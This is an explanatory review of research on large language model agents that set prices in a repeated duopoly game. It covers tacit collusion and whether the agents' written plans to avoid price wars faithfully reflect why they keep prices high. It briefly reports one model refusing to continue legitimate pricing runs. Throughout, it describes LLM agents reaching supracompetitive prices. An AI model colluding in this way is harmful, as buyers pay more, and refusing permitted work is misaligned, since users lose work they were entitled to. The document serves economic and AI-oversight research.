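# Price collusion by large language model agents and what their written reasoning about price wars shows

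## The pricing game, the agents and what counts as collusion

In economics, collusion is behaviour by which competing sellers keep their prices above the competitive level. In the familiar case, sellers talk to each other, agree on a price and share the extra profit, which competition law has long prohibited. But sellers can also reach high prices without communicating. If each expects a price cut to start a price war, a series of cuts by all sellers that lowers everyone's profit, each may prefer to leave its price unchanged. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to address under competition law because the law requires an agreement, and these sellers have not made one.

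Some firms now use large language models, programs that take written instructions and return written answers, to help set their prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. In the paper's experiments, language models set prices for competing sellers and were told only to seek long-run profit. The models settled on high prices, and some of the plans they wrote warned against price wars. Such a warning may be evidence that the model takes the later effects of a price cut into account, or it may only reproduce a kind of sentence about pricing that is common in the text the model was trained on. Distinguishing these explanations requires a market simple enough that its competitive price can be calculated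 exactly and used for comparison.

### The market

Most of the experiments use the same pricing game. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied it with Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error which prices are profitable. Fish and colleagues replaced those programs with language models. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes its demand model as the standard benchmark of the field.

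Two sellers each offer one product and choose their prices at the same moment, period after period. The products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller wins customers without winning all of them, and customers can also walk away and buy nothing. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first one sells

$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

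units and earns a profit of $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$. Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the profit formula is the cost of making a unit. The 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to customers; with a smaller number, more of them would switch for a small saving. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing, and the 100 only sets the scale. Each seller's term works as a weight, and its share of the market is its weight divided by the total.

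When both sellers charge 1.80, each sells 40.8 units and earns 32.7. If one drops its price to 1.70, it sells 50.7 units and earns 35.5, while the other's earnings fall to 27.2. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the other. If a rival charges 1.92, a seller that considers only the current period earns the most by charging about 1.66. The rival's best reply to 1.66 is about 1.55, the best reply to that is about 1.51, and the cuts keep shrinking until the price settles at about 1.47. At this competitive price, also called the Nash price, each seller earns 22.3 per period and neither gains by changing its own price alone.

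The monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge to maximise their combined profit, is about 1.92 and gives each seller a profit of 33.75. Any price above the competitive price of 1.47 counts as supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

Researchers often report results on a scale from 0 at the competitive benchmark to 1 at the monopoly benchmark. The scale can measure either prices or profits, and the two can give different results. If two sellers both charge 1.80, they score 0.72 on the price scale but 0.90 on the profit scale, because profit changes little near its peak. If they charge more than the monopoly price of 1.92, their price score rises above 1 while their profit score falls.

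Fish and colleagues also vary the scale of the money amounts. They use the amounts above in a third of their runs, multiply them by 3.2 in another third and by 10 in the rest, then divide the results by the same factor. Scaling doesn't change the economics, but a language model might treat a price of 19 differently from a price of 1.90, and they saw no reason to assume it wouldn't.

### Why a threat can hold prices up

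The benchmark numbers are enough to work out when a seller with an eye on the future would refrain from undercutting. The profits in a single period are these:

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own units | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 47.1 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| The seller undercuts | 1.66 | 1.92 | 62.2 | 41.2 |
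| The rival undercuts | 1.92 | 1.66 | 21.7 | 20.1 |

The rival could use a blunt reward-punishment strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. It charges 1.92 as long as both sellers have always done so, and 1.47 forever after any cut. A seller that cuts to 1.66 earns 41.17 instead of 33.75 in that period, a one-time gain of 7.42. From the next period on, its best option is to charge 1.47 too, which earns it 22.29 per period, 11.46 less than before the cut.

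How much those later losses count depends on the seller's patience. The usual measure is the discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. The losses add up to

$$11.46 \times (\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots) = 11.46 \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

and they outweigh the gain of 7.42 once $\delta$ exceeds 7.42 / (7.42 + 11.46), or about 0.39. That is not much patience. At 0.95, a common choice in these simulations, the losses come to about 218 against a gain of 7.42.

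The punishment also doesn't have to be permanent. A single period at 1.47, followed by a return to 1.92, is enough to deter a price cut for any discount factor above about 0.65. Calvano and colleagues describe similar behavior in their Q-learning agents, which punish for a limited time and then gradually return to high prices.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the seller must care about later periods. A myopic agent, which aims only at the current period's profit, has a discount factor of 0 and always cuts. Second, the seller must reasonably expect the rival to retaliate. This expectation is reasonable under the grim trigger because once both sellers are at 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Third, there must be no final period that both sellers know in advance. In a known final period no threat remains, so each seller would cut. Knowing this, each would also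 cut in the period before, and so on back to the start. Fish and colleagues stop their runs after 300 periods, but they do not mention an end in the prompt.

The margin also depends on the market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prove for a simpler demand curve that sellers need more patience to sustain a higher price, because a price cut wins more customers when the rival's price is high. A high price is also harder to sustain with more sellers. In the four-seller version of the game in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 raises its profit from 20 to 34, on the scale used above, and lowers each rival's to 8. Repeating the grim-trigger calculation for four sellers gives a threshold of about 0.56 instead of 0.39.

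A self-interested seller with some foresight could therefore rationally keep its price at 1.92. But as long as nobody cuts prices, that seller looks the same as one that posts 1.92 out of habit, so we can't tell from the price alone why a seller keeps it there.

### How a language model becomes a seller

A language model has no memory between calls, so Fish and colleagues describe the situation again in text for each seller in every period. They use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in the main experiments because it was the only one of five candidates that reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitors.

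The prompt opens with the goal of setting prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run. It then continues in one of two ways, labelled P1 and P2. P1 repeats the emphasis on profit and adds that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encourages riskier experiments and includes the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars. The prompt then gives the cost per unit and a price ceiling above which no customer would buy, which is 4.51 in the runs with the smallest currency unit. Finally, it lists the seller's own price, sales and profit and the rival's price for up to 100 past periods. The prompt does not include the demand formula, so the model has to infer from this record how customers respond to prices.

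The rest of the prompt is two short files that the model wrote in the previous period, one for insights about pricing and the other, the plans file, for what to try next. Both files start out empty. Whatever the model writes replaces the old content, so an idea stays in a file only if the model copies it each time.

The model then fills in a form with four fields in a fixed order: observations and thoughts, new plans, new insights and, last, the price. Text that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought, and asking for it tends to improve performance on complex problems. Fish and colleagues note that everything before the price, including the plans, can be counted as chain of thought.

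The paper prints an example prompt for period 10 of a run. The latest plan in it is to stay 0.25 to 0.50 below the competitor and to "coast for a few rounds" while collecting data. The price history below the plan lists both sellers at 1.85 in round 8 and both at 1.80 in round 9, with no gap between them. A reader therefore cannot infer the price from the plan, although the mismatch does not prove inconsistency, since the sellers set their prices at the same time and neither can be sure of a gap.

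To test whether the files matter, Fish and colleagues erased them between periods in a market with a single seller. The agent reached the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs with both files in place, 11 with only the plans erased, 12 with only the insights erased, and 6 with both erased. Some written memory helps, but either file alone works about as well as both, at least when the agent has no rival. The test concerns the usefulness of notes in general and gives no particular reason to think that a sentence about price wars determines the price.

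The sellers can communicate only through their prices. Neither can see the other's prompt, files or reasoning, and neither is told that its competitor is a computer program, let alone a copy of the same model. Fish and colleagues also rule out the possibility that text from one seller could reach another through later training, because OpenAI excludes their queries from its training data.

Other studies keep this general design but change the details. Keppo and colleagues use an open model based on DeepSeek-R1, write a discount factor into the prompt and show each seller the multi-period strategy it last declared. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, give each seller only the two previous prices and its accumulated profit, and ask for step-by-step reasoning before each choice. The agents of Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, see the last 30 periods and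 a note to themselves of at most 60 words. These differences limit how far the studies can be compared. A plan that appears again in the next prompt can affect the next price directly, whereas reasoning that is not carried over can affect it only through the price it led to. OpenAI also hides the reasoning of its GPT-5.4 models, so Tran and Yu could examine only the notes those agents wrote.

### Broad and strict senses of collusion

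Researchers who report that pricing agents collude do not all mean the same thing by collusion. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition from the economists Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, who count as algorithmic collusion any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed it. The four economists offered this definition as a stopgap because they thought it was too early for a precise one.

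In the strict sense, high prices are collusive only if punishment sustains them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trace this idea to the theory of repeated games. They define a reward-punishment scheme as a prescribed path of prices together with responses that make departing from it unprofitable. Carrying out those responses must also be in the punisher's interest. Without such a scheme, they argue, high prices are an artefact of how the agents learned. Tran and Yu also define collusion by enforcement rather than by outcomes.

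Keppo and colleagues deliberately judge collusion by outcomes. They call prices collusive when sellers converge on a stable level above the competitive one. They point out that high prices harm buyers whatever process produces them, and that nobody can observe the thoughts of human executives either. Lee and Park also judge by outcomes, scoring collusion by profit relative to the two benchmarks. Fish and colleagues require only high prices to call an outcome collusive, but they also look for signs of reward and punishment, as Calvano and colleagues had done with Q-learning agents.

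The disagreement is partly about remedies. Tran and Yu observe that a cartel held together by threats calls for one response, and prices that are high because the agents misread their market call for another. The disagreement is also about whether a threat is necessary. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports a proof that a seller which never reacts to its rival, and so cannot threaten anyone, can still lead a well-behaved learning algorithm to set high prices. The computer scientist Jason Hartline declined to call that collusion because collusion requires two parties. The economist Mallesh Pai said regulators will find it hard to object to a price when they cannot point to a threat or an agreement.

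The broad sense of collusion is too weak for judging what an agent's written reasoning is worth, because almost any process could produce a high price. The strict sense comes closer but is still not enough. Tran and Yu count as enforcement any response that makes a price cut unprofitable, and a seller that simply copies its rival's last price can meet that test without anticipating anything. They also distinguish two roles that the word "collusion" covers. An enforcing agent punishes price cuts, while a deterred agent keeps its own price high because it expects punishment, and may never punish anyone itself.

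### Consequence-sensitive strategies and faithful reasoning

Taken literally, a statement such as "avoid a price war" suggests a consequence-sensitive strategy, in which the agent chooses an action based on what it expects to follow and changes its choice when those expectations change. A seller that holds its price at 1.80 for fear of retaliation should behave differently if the rival can no longer respond, or if only the current period's profit counts, whereas a seller that holds 1.80 because that price worked last time has no such reason to change. In an undisturbed market the two sellers are indistinguishable, and they may well write the same sentence to explain their price.

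Under this definition, a rough expectation that price cuts lead to trouble is enough, provided the agent's price depends on it. The agent does not need to be conscious, have inner experience or carry out the discounting calculation above.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reports what actually led to the model's output. Lee and Park approach it by comparing what an agent says influenced its price with the influences that show up in its pricing record. If an agent writes that it is following the competitor while its prices track only its own past prices, the text is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

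An agent can have either property without the other. One that writes "I will repeat last period's price" and does so is perfectly faithful but doesn't consider consequences. Another might respond to every change in future conditions but write only a few stock phrases about customer demand. The sentence about the price war is good evidence of foresight only when the expectation it expresses is also what keeps the price up.

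## Rival explanations of a stated fear of price wars, and how to tell them apart

An agent that keeps charging 1.80 and writes "avoid a price war" in its plans file may really expect retaliation for a price cut and weigh it against the gain. Fish and colleagues lean towards this explanation. They conclude from the plans and prices together that their agents believe the opponent follows a reward-punishment strategy, but they caution that an agent may not interpret such a sentence as a human would. Four other explanations fit the same price and sentence.

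The agent may be repeating common business advice in its plans file and then following that advice when it reads the file in the next period. In that case, the text influences the price, but neither the rival's behaviour nor the value of future profit influences the text. Fish and colleagues do not determine what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars, because nobody can yet trace a model's output precisely to particular training documents.

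The price may also come from a fixed habit, such as a standard markup or a tendency toward round numbers, and not from the written reasoning. Tran and Yu trained a small language model by trial and error against copies of itself and found that it charged cost plus 0.5. When they multiplied all money amounts by 10, it still added 0.5, although the competitive markup had risen from 0.47 to 4.7. In the original currency, this habit happened to put the price near the competitive level, but a habit of adding 0.9 would have looked like collusion.

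The agent may instead misjudge demand and so optimise badly. When both sellers raise their prices from 1.80 to the monopoly price, each one's sales fall from 40.8 units to 36.5 and its profit rises from 32.7 to 33.75. If only one seller raises its price, its sales fall to 29.5 units and its profit to 27.3. If the two prices have mostly moved together, an agent may mistake the mild fall in sales for the effect of its own price alone, and settle at 1.92 without considering retaliation. Fish and colleagues asked agents with the P1 prompt whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more, and the agents consistently said yes, but an agent can answer that correctly and still badly underestimate the size of the effect.

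Finally, the agent may be inclined to cooperate whatever the payoff. After learning to predict text, commercial models get further training that rewards answers people like. This could conceivably make a model reluctant to take business from another seller and lead it to describe that reluctance in the usual vocabulary of pricing.

These explanations can combine. An agent might drift to 1.80 out of habit and stay there partly because it expects trouble from a cut.

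### What each explanation predicts

To help tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can replace the agent's plan, make the rival cut its price, tell the agent that only current profit counts, or give it a rival that cannot react.

| Explanation | The plan is different | The rival cuts its price | The future stops mattering | The rival cannot retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects retaliation and weighs it | Price moves if the new plan changes the expectation | At least a partial cut; perhaps punishment | Price falls | Price falls |
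| Repeats advice and follows it | Price follows the new text | Depends on the text | No change while the text stays the same | No change while the text stays the same |
| Follows a fixed habit | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Misjudges demand | No change, unless the plan corrects the mistake | A cut that fits its mistaken view of demand | No change | No change |
| Cooperates whatever the payoff | Little change | Holds its price or soon returns to it | No change | No change |

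Replacing the plan is a good test of whether the text affects the agent's prices. It is a much weaker test of whether the agent weighs retaliation or just follows whatever is written in its file, since either kind of agent should charge more after reading a warning about price wars.

A seller's response to a rival's price cut is also easy to misread as punishment. In the standard game, the best reply to a price of 1.92 is 1.66, and the best reply to 1.66 is 1.55. Even a seller that considers only current profit therefore lowers its price by roughly 0.4 for each unit its rival cuts. Tran and Yu put this baseline between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut, and only a larger response suggests punishment.

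The two right-hand columns are the most useful for telling the explanations apart, because only an agent that weighs retaliation should lower its price in both cases regardless of what its old notes recommend. Against a rival stuck at 1.92, its price should fall only to 1.66, which is still supracompetitive, so the test should look for a change in price rather than a low price. An agent that stays at 1.92 gives up about 7.4 in every period, or 18 percent of what it could earn.

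A language model learns about the new conditions through words, which makes its response harder to interpret. Told that only today's profit matters, it may write "undercut now", but that is also stock advice, so one such change is weak evidence. Recitation becomes a poor explanation if the agent's prices keep adjusting correctly across many settings, including some where the stock advice would lose money. An agent that revises its plan when the expected consequences change, and prices accordingly, has a consequence-sensitive strategy even if it could not do this without writing. A failure to adjust is also ambiguous, since the agent may not have understood that its rival can no longer react.

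### Fearing punishment and delivering it

An agent that punishes a rival's price cuts is not necessarily deterred from cutting its own prices by fear of punishment. That fear can even make it less willing to punish, because an agent that takes "avoid a price war" seriously has a reason not to answer a cut with another cut, which is how a price war starts.

Two such agents could both keep their price at 1.92 because each fears retaliation that the other would not carry out. Neither would discover this unless one of them cut its price. The market would look like a cartel with a working punishment scheme, although the first seller to cut its price would profit.

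The two claims therefore need separate tests. To test whether an agent is deterred, the experimenter must change what that agent can expect to follow from a price cut and watch the agent's own price. To test whether it enforces, the experimenter must make its rival cut and watch how the agent responds. Evidence of one property does not establish the other, even when both sellers are copies of one model. Tran and Yu trained a language model that kept its price high against a rival that copied its last price, but did not react when its rival cut.

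### Q-learning agents and the forced price cut

The same argument arose earlier over agents that produce no written reasoning. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning agents which set quantities restricted output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the agents had no memory and gave no weight to future profit, conditions under which a threat cannot work. Calvano and colleagues took this as a warning that high prices may only reflect a failure to learn, so their own study examined strategies as well as prices.

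Each of their agents keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge in every situation it could face. The situation, or state, is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 states and 3,375 cells to fill in. After charging price $a$ in state $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, the agent updates one cell:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

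Here $s'$ is the state that follows, $\delta$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The agent picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest value in its table. If the rival has tended to charge low prices after a cut, the state after a cut has a low value. This lowers the value of cutting, which is the closest a Q-learning agent comes to fearing a price war.

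Calvano and colleagues ran each pair of agents until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This typically took several hundred thousand periods, and in some settings millions. Profits were then 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. In 1,000 finished sessions, they then forced one agent to undercut for a single period, charging the price that would earn it the most against the rival's existing price. Both agents then went back to their learned strategies.

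On average, the rival cut its own price in the next period. Prices then recovered, usually within five to seven periods. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the most common level, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The agent that undercut lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Tran and Yu repeated the exercise with their own Q-learning agents and measured a response of 1.3 per unit of the cut, far above what current profit alone would justify.

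Two details suggest that the agents did more than return to their earlier prices after a disturbance. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. The agent that had undercut did so even though its rival's last price was still high, and Calvano and colleagues argue that it must have been anticipating the punishment. In the terms used above, this is evidence of deterrence as well as enforcement.

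They also ran equivalents of the tests in the table's last two columns. Agents without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, of which the coarse price grid could account for about 12 points. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly, contrary to theory. The researchers attribute this to the updating formula, in which a lower discount factor also makes the agent overwrite its old estimates faster.

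### Punishment or a by-product of learning

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, forced the price up rather than down, and aggressive price wars still followed. A seller protecting a high price has no obvious reason to punish a rival for raising its price. They also found that the algorithms sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from those too. This looks more like a reaction to anything unfamiliar than the defence of a profitable arrangement.

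Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) answered an earlier version of this objection in *Algorithmic collusion*. They point out that a grim trigger punishes any departure, including a price rise, so punishing price rises is compatible with what they call genuine collusion. They concede that the behaviour is puzzling and deserves more research. Their reply is sound as a point about equilibrium, but an outside observer who sees a low price after a forced cut can no longer assume that the cut itself caused it, because the break in routine may have.

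A more basic objection is that agents can reach high prices even when they cannot punish each other. *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) analyses Q-learning agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Agents that stop experimenting too early can get stuck in the mistaken belief that cooperation pays more, and each further round of cooperation reinforces it. Agents that keep experimenting at a constant rate eventually learn to defect. In simulations of a market where firms choose quantities, more thorough experimentation also reduced cooperation, and several more sophisticated learning algorithms did not cooperate at all.

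Calvano and colleagues showed in a 2023 note that both outcomes occur, depending on how the agents explore. In their market, the cheaper seller wins every customer, the unit cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 2. One group of agents experimented at random, as in the 2020 study. The other group started with profit estimates that were far too high for every price, so whichever price an agent tried earned less than estimated, which led the agent to try another. Without memory, the random experimenters went down to about 1.07, the lowest price on the grid above cost, while the agents with inflated estimates stayed well above it.

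With a one-period memory, the agents with inflated estimates kept their prices high even when the discount factor was close to zero. The random experimenters priced competitively at low discount factors and reached over 80 percent of monopoly profit only when they were patient. The patient random experimenters also punished forced price cuts, whereas the agents with inflated estimates did not when they lacked memory or patience. Calvano and colleagues call high prices spurious when agents don't punish cuts, because the agents are merely missing a chance to earn more.

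The result supports their original study but does not extend it to other learners or markets. Abada and colleagues found that more advanced algorithms compete, while the 2023 note cites work by Frick in which algorithms of a similar type learned genuine collusion, and did so faster than Q-learning. Tran and Yu found that Q-learning agents that punish deviations in the pricing game do not do so in a simulated financial market. The agents there traded cautiously enough to close 86 percent of the gap to the cartel outcome, but when Tran and Yu made one agent trade more aggressively, its rivals did not react and the deviation was profitable. The agents had abandoned aggressive orders because noise made those orders look bad early on.

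Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, question whether a forced price cut can show collusion at all. They reduced the pricing game to two prices, 1.47 and 1.92, so that each seller had only 16 possible strategies, and worked out every equilibrium. Two of the equilibria contain a reward and a punishment. In 1,000 simulations, about 57 percent of the pairs of sellers reached neither of these two equilibria, although by the end both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time.

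They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being collusive. Sellers A and B both charge 1.92, except in the period right after A alone has charged 1.47, when both charge 1.47. If an experimenter forces A to cut, B's price drops in the next period, both prices then recover, and A has lost money for any discount factor above about 0.27. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But A never reacts to a cut by B, so B could charge 1.47 in every period and earn 36.8 instead of 33.75. B's price stays high because B misses this opportunity, without any threat from A.

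The example is a reason to force each seller in turn to cut its price. It does only limited damage to the 2020 study, because Calvano and colleagues also calculated how much each agent could gain by switching to the best reply to its rival's strategy. B forgoes about 8 percent of the profit it could earn, whereas the average loss in their main experiment was 0.2 percent, so pairs like A and B must have been rare there. Den Boer and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that a small loss indicates at most that the agents are near an equilibrium, which need not involve punishment. They add that averages over 1,000 sessions can hide sessions with a different pattern, and they ask for a formal definition of punishment and a count of the sessions that meet it.

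Their other main objection is that the agents learn too slowly. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 percent of the total value of a firm's profits, but the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. The version published in *Management Science* in 2026, also titled *Artificial Collusion*, adds that the sellers must adopt the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which itself suggests an explicit agreement. Much of this does not apply to language models, which are already trained and reached high prices within the 300 periods of Fish and colleagues' runs. The problem with A and B still applies, because it depends only on how two sellers respond to each other, not on how they came to respond that way.

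### High prices with no threat at all

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that a high price can arise without a threat or a mistake, a possibility that both sides exclude in all of these disputes. In their model, one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, a learning rule that in the long run earns at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. The other then sets a fixed probability for each price and draws from those probabilities in every period. This rules out threats, because its prices don't respond to what its competitor does.

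Quanta Magazine explains that the probabilities that work best put a lot of weight on very high prices and spread the rest over a range of lower ones. The learning seller learns that its competitor usually charges high prices, so it raises its own. The unresponsive seller then profits in periods when it happens to draw the lower price. Both earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue. The proofs guarantee only a small share, but numerical evidence suggests the share is about 74 percent or more.

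Even a poor pricing policy leads to a similar outcome, as long as it earns the second seller at least as much as picking prices at random. If the first seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, which belongs to a stricter class of learning rules, the second can draw its prices from a fixed set of probabilities such that neither would gain by switching to a different algorithm. The outcome is therefore not a failure to optimise in the usual sense. If both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms, however, prices fall to the competitive level.

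The argument assumes that sellers commit to an algorithm for a long time, and it does not show that language models behave like either seller. But it complicates the test with a rival that cannot retaliate. An agent may charge a high price in that test because a high price is the best reply to what the rival does. The experimenter has to calculate the best reply to the particular rival before treating a high price as evidence of habit, error or goodwill.

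### What written reasoning could add

Calvano and colleagues could read off what each agent would do in all 225 states, including those it never visited. Researchers still disagreed about what the behaviour meant, because a complete list of responses does not show how they arose or whether "punishment" is the right name for them. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, which can face far too many situations, so the behavioural evidence will always be less complete.

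Written plans can partly make up for this. As long as nobody cuts prices, the plan may be the only visible difference between an agent that expects retaliation and one that has never considered a cut. A plan can also state a belief specific enough to check. If an agent writes that its rival matches every cut within a period, past prices may show whether this is true, and an experimenter can build a rival for which it is false. If the agent writes that customers barely notice prices, the problem is more likely to be misjudged demand. An experimenter can also edit a plan and rerun the market from that point to test whether the words affect the price.

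The agent's written plan cannot establish that the rival would retaliate, since that depends on the rival. It also does not show where the agent's expectation came from. A Q-learning agent gives price cuts a low value because of what followed them in that market, against that opponent. A language model can take its view of price wars from its training data and write it down before any rival has punished it for a cut. That view may be sensible, as an experienced manager's would be on the first day in a new market, or it may be wrong about this competitor, and the plan's wording would be the same in both cases.

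## First check: whether the agents' prices are above the competitive level

A plan to avoid price wars matters only if the agents' prices are in fact high. This is easy to check in the standard game, since anyone can calculate the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92 from the demand formula. Interpreting a high price is harder and depends partly on whether the agent can set sensible prices at all.

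### Pricing without a competitor

An agent that can't find the most profitable price when it has the market to itself may charge too much against a rival because it prices badly. Fish and colleagues therefore use a model in a market with several firms only if it performs well as a monopolist. They tested five models as the only seller in a market, each in three runs of 300 periods, one at each currency scale. The instruction text was only the opening that P1 and P2 share. The best price in this market is about 1.80. An owner of two products can charge more, 1.92, because it keeps the customers that one product loses to the other. A run passed if the 10th and 90th percentiles of the prices in its last 100 periods were both within 5 percent of the best price.

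GPT-4 passed in all three runs. It came close to the most profitable price within 100 periods and from then on earned 99 percent of the possible profit in 96 percent of periods. None of the other models passed in any run. Claude Instant settled on a stable but wrong price in every run, and GPT-3.5 did so in only one of three. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two runs, in one case on the grounds that its advice might manipulate prices or exploit consumers. Llama 2 never followed the answer format.

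Claude Instant failed the test by holding a steady but wrong price when it had no rival. If such a model erred upwards in a market with two sellers, its price would look like collusion, and the test is meant to catch that mistake. GPT-4's success is also evidence that it wasn't just adding a fixed amount to its cost. A seller that did so, like the small model that Tran and Yu trained, could have passed at most one of the three runs, because the right markup differed tenfold between the smallest and the largest currency unit.

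GPT-4 needed its notes to reach the monopoly price reliably. In the memory test described earlier, all 12 runs with both files reached that price, against 6 of 12 with both files erased. The agent wrote its plans and insights in every version of the test, and the experimenters deleted them only before the next period, so it could always reason in writing before setting a price. The worse results must therefore come from being unable to read the old notes. The agent could still see up to 100 periods of its own prices, sales and profits, but that record alone was often not enough. Competence in this test depends on both the model and its files, so a study that changes either would benefit from repeating the test. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up that adapts the pricing game to other models, reports both a competency score for pricing alone and a collusiveness score, although its pricing experiments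 are small and preliminary.

An agent that passes the test when it is the only seller can still misjudge demand from its sales when two sellers' prices move together.

### Two instruction texts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, with 21 runs each for P1 and P2. Both sellers in a run received the same text. The results are averages over the last 50 of each run's 300 periods. Both texts tell the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 warns against undermining profitability, while P2 encourages riskier experiments and says that undercutting increases sales. P2 also tells the agent to commit to a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

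Prices were above the competitive level with both texts. The P2 sellers charged 1.69 on average, with a median of 1.66, and earned 28.6 per period. Both their prices and their profits were about halfway between the two benchmarks. The P1 sellers charged substantially more (p < 0.00001), and in some runs they charged more than the monopoly price. Their combined profit was also higher (p < 0.05) and close to the maximum a single owner could earn.

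The price gap between the two texts makes it hard to infer an agent's reasoning from its price. The market and the stated goal were the same, and neither text mentions how a rival might react, so the calculation of when a threat deters a price cut gives the same result for both. Yet a few lines of general advice changed the price substantially. Knowledge of demand doesn't explain the gap, because P1 agents also know that undercutting typically sells more. The P1 agents may have expected harsher retaliation, or they may have taken the warning about profitability as advice against low prices. Because the texts differ in several phrases, the price results can't show which phrase mattered.

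A further 21 runs paired a P1 seller with a P2 seller. Both again priced above the competitive level. The P1 seller charged more (p < 0.05), and the P2 seller earned more (p < 0.0001) because its price was closer to the best reply for a single period. The P1 seller also charged less than P1 sellers did against each other, so it does not charge the same price in every market. But a seller that maximized only its current profit would also have charged less, because the best reply to a cheaper rival is a lower price. It is also unclear why the P1 seller kept its price above that of a rival that was earning more. It may have been avoiding a price war, or it may not have detected the difference in profits, since its prompt lists the rival's prices but not its profits.

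### The repeat with GPT-5.2

In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. They used its "high" setting for reasoning effort and gave it no hint about collusion. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both well above the competitive level of 1.47. The average profit was 27.19 and the median 29.19.

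The averages need careful reading because prices must have differed a good deal between sellers, periods or runs. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 in every period would each earn 32.5, over 5 more than these sellers earned on average. On the 0-to-1 scale, the average price is 0.70 and the average profit only 0.43, while the median price is 0.55 and the median profit 0.60. GPT-4 had come closer to monopoly profit with the same text.

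Prices also stayed high in several variations of the experiment. When Fish and colleagues let overall demand shift at random from period to period, and told the agents that conditions were changing, agents given either text still set supracompetitive prices, and those given P1 set higher ones. When one product was better than the other, both sellers still charged more than their competitive prices, although the difference between P1 and P2 was only marginally significant in that smaller experiment (p < 0.10). Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit barely changed prices under P2.

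The experiments also included repeated auctions in which two bidders value the item equally and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Competition should drive both bids up to the full value, but whether it did depended on the wording of the agents' instructions. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, the outcome was collusive, with agents often bidding well below the full value and keeping 11.5 percent of it as profit on average. When the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often, the outcome was competitive, and agents kept 0.6 percent.

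### What the seller can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, rebuilt the experiment with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the P1 wording, then varied the market information the agent received. In some versions they hid the rival's price. In others they replaced the list of past periods with a summary with one row for each price the seller had charged, showing its average sales, average profit and recent trend. The last version made both changes and asked the model to assign a probability to each of 21 prices instead of choosing a single price. The program then drew prices from that distribution for the next 50 periods. They ran each version five times.

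| Version | Average price | Position between competitive (0) and monopoly (1) price |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of periods, rival's price visible | 1.91 | 0.97 |
| Rival's price hidden | 1.73 | 0.56 |
| History summarised | 1.71 | 0.53 |
| Rival's price hidden and history summarised | 1.61 | 0.31 |
| Both, with probabilities set every 50 periods | 1.53 | 0.14 |

Hiding the rival's price gave uneven results, from 0.25 to 0.93 across the five runs, whereas the summary lowered the price in every run. Asking for probabilities without changing the information did not lower prices, and neither did shortening the memory. Sellers that saw only the last five periods, in full, scored 1.13, so the form of the record matters more than its length.

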